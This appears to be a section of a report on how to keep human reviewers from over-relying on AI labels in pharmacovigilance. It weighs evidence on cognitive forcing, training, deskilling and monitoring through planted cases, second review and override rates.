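Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. The participants were lay people, so their dislike may matter more than the size of the effect, because a safety scientist who finds a step irritating will look for a way around it.

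Evidence from doctors gives less support to having reviewers answer before they see the AI's opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored at least as well as those who recorded their own answer beforehand. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research on decision support in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came early but hardly helped after doctors had formed a hypothesis.

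These results don't establish which order of work is better for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors, because Everett's group did not deliberately include wrong advice. A fairer test would compare the same two orders with wrong advice added to some cases.

The trial is more informative about how such a procedure works in practice. Of the 43 doctors who had to answer first, 6 did not always follow the instructions, and some gave the system the case without their own answers. The system was supposed to compare the two opinions and criticise both, but it left out the comparison in about 10% of this group's cases. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case on average, against 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Without those 6 doctors, the average was 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first, and the difference was statistically significant.

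When reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, the company gets a record of their unaided judgement, even if their decisions don't improve. It would not need this record for every case. A safety department could require a first answer for a random tenth of reports and for any report that mentions a hospital or a death.

### Training

Training is easy to organise and document, but its effect on over-reliance is uncertain. In the 2025 trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training did significantly worse when given flawed advice. In the 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues required at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output. The cues still raised scores by 7.6 points, so training alone had left room for improvement. Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison.

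AHRQ describes habits that training would have to overcome. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. A scientist who suspects that a report is minor may check a "non-serious" label less thoroughly than one that surprises her. Another is functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer makes it hard to think of less obvious ones. People can learn about both habits in a lecture, but they rarely notice them in themselves while working.

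Practice with feedback seems more likely to work. A scientist could judge 50 past reports with the tool's labels visible, then see which wrong labels she accepted. If most of those labels were on reports from patients themselves, she would know to check such reports more closely. Few experiments on human–AI teams have included such feedback, so this is mostly a reasonable guess.

Medical schools are starting to try such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in AI chatbot. The researchers note that few studies have evaluated automation bias at this stage of training. A drug company would mainly need reviewers' time and a set of cases with reliable answers, which it would have to update when the tool changes.

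### After months of use

Most experiments last an hour or two and contain many errors. At work, errors may be so rare that attention fades over the months, which AHRQ calls a vigilance decrement. If a scientist reads 50 reports a day, a tool that is 95% accurate gives her two or three wrong labels a day, while one that is 99.9% accurate gives her about one a month. If she misses half of those, she catches one about every two months and has little day-to-day evidence that careful reading is still worthwhile.

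A reviewer's workload may grow because managers can treat the time AI saves as spare capacity. If she checks 50 reports in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has nine minutes for each. If her quota doubles, she has four and a half minutes. A company that wants real review therefore has to limit the quota and accept that it will save less time.

Reviewers may also remember less about cases that AI summarizes for them. AHRQ points to the generation effect: people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A scientist who writes her own summary of an unusual liver injury may recall it when a similar report arrives three weeks later, but she may miss the connection if she only approved an AI summary. Scoring individual cases would not reveal this loss, because both summaries could be accurate.

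The longer-term worry is deskilling, a decline in what people can do without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, which was active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when endoscopists were getting used to the software.

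The share of these examinations in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. A loss of skill that large within about three months would be alarming.

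However, Budzyń's group did not randomise the periods, so something else may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and general trends over time as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

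A heavier workload could also explain the decline. The analysis covers 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI but excluding roughly 400 from the settling-in period. If these counts reflect actual workload, the endoscopists were much busier in the second period and may have had less time to look. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

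Not every measure got worse, since the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was practically the same in both periods. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when working without the software. Patients would be worse off either way, but practice would remedy lost skill and might not help with lost attention.

A prospective study in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

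| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely. However, AI had not improved their detection rate, and people who gain little from a tool may never come to rely on it. The inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 months more practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

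The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a "reassuring signal". The evidence for deskilling is therefore mixed. It also comes from a fast visual task, so it may be a poor guide to how long a toxicologist or an assessor keeps a skill.

Regular work without AI may not be enough to keep reviewers' skills from declining. In the Polish study, endoscopists still performed 47% of the examined colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, yet their detection rate fell. Unaided cases at least let an organisation notice a decline, if someone compares them with a baseline from before the tool was introduced. The organisation loses the time that AI would have saved on those cases.

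### Monitoring the review itself

A measure that works in a trial may stop working in a busy department, so an organisation has to keep checking that it works. The draft Annex 22 would have manufacturers monitor some operators and keep records (clauses 3.3 and 10.5), but it does not specify what to measure.

Planted test cases are the most direct check of whether a reviewer catches the AI tool's errors. The company takes old reports with well-established answers, attaches wrong labels that the tool has produced before, and mixes them into a scientist's normal work. It has to keep them out of the safety database, where duplicates could look like a real pattern. If the scientist catches 7 of 10 planted errors in a month, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If she catches 84 of 120 over a year, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 78%. Planted cases may also help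 her stay attentive, because she sees errors more often and can learn afterwards which ones she missed.

They show only how she handles errors that the company already knows about. To check for others, the company needs a blind second review, in which another scientist judges a random sample without seeing the tool's label or the first decision. A panel then settles disagreements, since the second scientist will make mistakes too. If the tool is 95% accurate, a sample of 300 reports contains about 15 wrong labels. If the first reviewers caught 8 of them, the true share of wrong labels that they catch could be anywhere between about 27% and 79%. Six months of such samples would narrow the margin to about plus or minus 10 points.

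In a department with ten scientists who read 10,000 reports a month, these two checks would take about 5% of the staff's time. This estimate assumes that each scientist reads ten planted cases, 300 reports get a second review, each report takes nine minutes, and a three-person panel spends ten minutes on each of about 40 disagreements.

Override rates are easy to collect because the software can record them. They are comparable only if the department assigns reports at random, since otherwise one scientist may get harder cases. Suppose ten scientists each read 1,000 reports a month, and most override about 40 labels. If one scientist overrides only 5, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the tool is 95% accurate, about 50 of the labels she reviewed were wrong, so she must have accepted at least 45 of them.

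A scientist who overrides 120 labels may be unusually good at spotting errors or may be replacing correct labels with wrong ones, and only a second review can show which. Managers should use the override rate to decide whose work to check. They should not make it a target, because a scientist could meet it by overriding labels at random.

Some errors become visible only across many decisions. In a column for Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari of TrustBridge Compliance describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from approved procedures or expected results). The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person who reported it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and corrective measures. The quality team approved each classification, and each seemed reasonable.

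During a periodic review, the company compared the classifications by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model was trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and rated deviations low or medium when those words were absent. Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not included in its training data.

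This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. It gives no figures, and nobody outside the company can check it. It is still a plausible example of an error that careful reviewers could approve for months. A packaging specialist might have caught the error earlier, but a reviewer who reads one incident at a time has no reason to question a medium rating.

Comparing sites reveals a problem sooner when high-risk events are more common. If 20% of deviations at similar sites are high risk, a run of 14 without one would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. If only 5% are high risk, the run would have to reach 59 to be that unlikely. A small site could need a year or more to record 59 deviations, so assessing the tool before using it there is safer than waiting for a trend. Comparing sites also cannot reveal an error that affects all of them equally.

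No published trial seems to have tested whether this kind of monitoring makes reviewers better. Monitoring can show that a review is failing, but the company then has to respond, for example by lowering the quota, redesigning the screen or withdrawing the tool. The table rates the evidence that each measure helps reviewers catch wrong outputs.

| Measure | Best evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
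| Accuracy reminder with confidence signals | Randomised trial with 72 physicians, who scored 7.6 points higher; effect on good advice unclear | Promising, but only one trial | Low, plus a new test of the signals for each version |
| Highlighting what influenced the model | Randomised study with 457 clinicians; no protection from a biased model | Fairly good evidence that it helps little | Development and reading time |
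| Step-by-step reasoning | Randomised experiment with 101 radiologists; better accuracy, but wrong advice followed about as often | Weak for catching errors | Three times as much text to read |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Less over-reliance among lay people; no overall advantage in a trial with 70 doctors, without planted errors | Mixed | About 15% more time per case when doctors followed the instructions |
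| Training | Trained physicians still misled; no untrained group for comparison | Weak | Several hours per reviewer, with updates |
| Regular work without AI | Conflicting studies of skill loss; no test of the remedy | Weak | The time AI would have saved on those cases |
| Planted cases and blind second review | No trial | Good for measuring review, unknown for improving it | About 5% of staff time in the example above |
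| Override rates and trends by site | One consultant's account of a trend that exposed an error | Weak, though useful as an alarm | Low |
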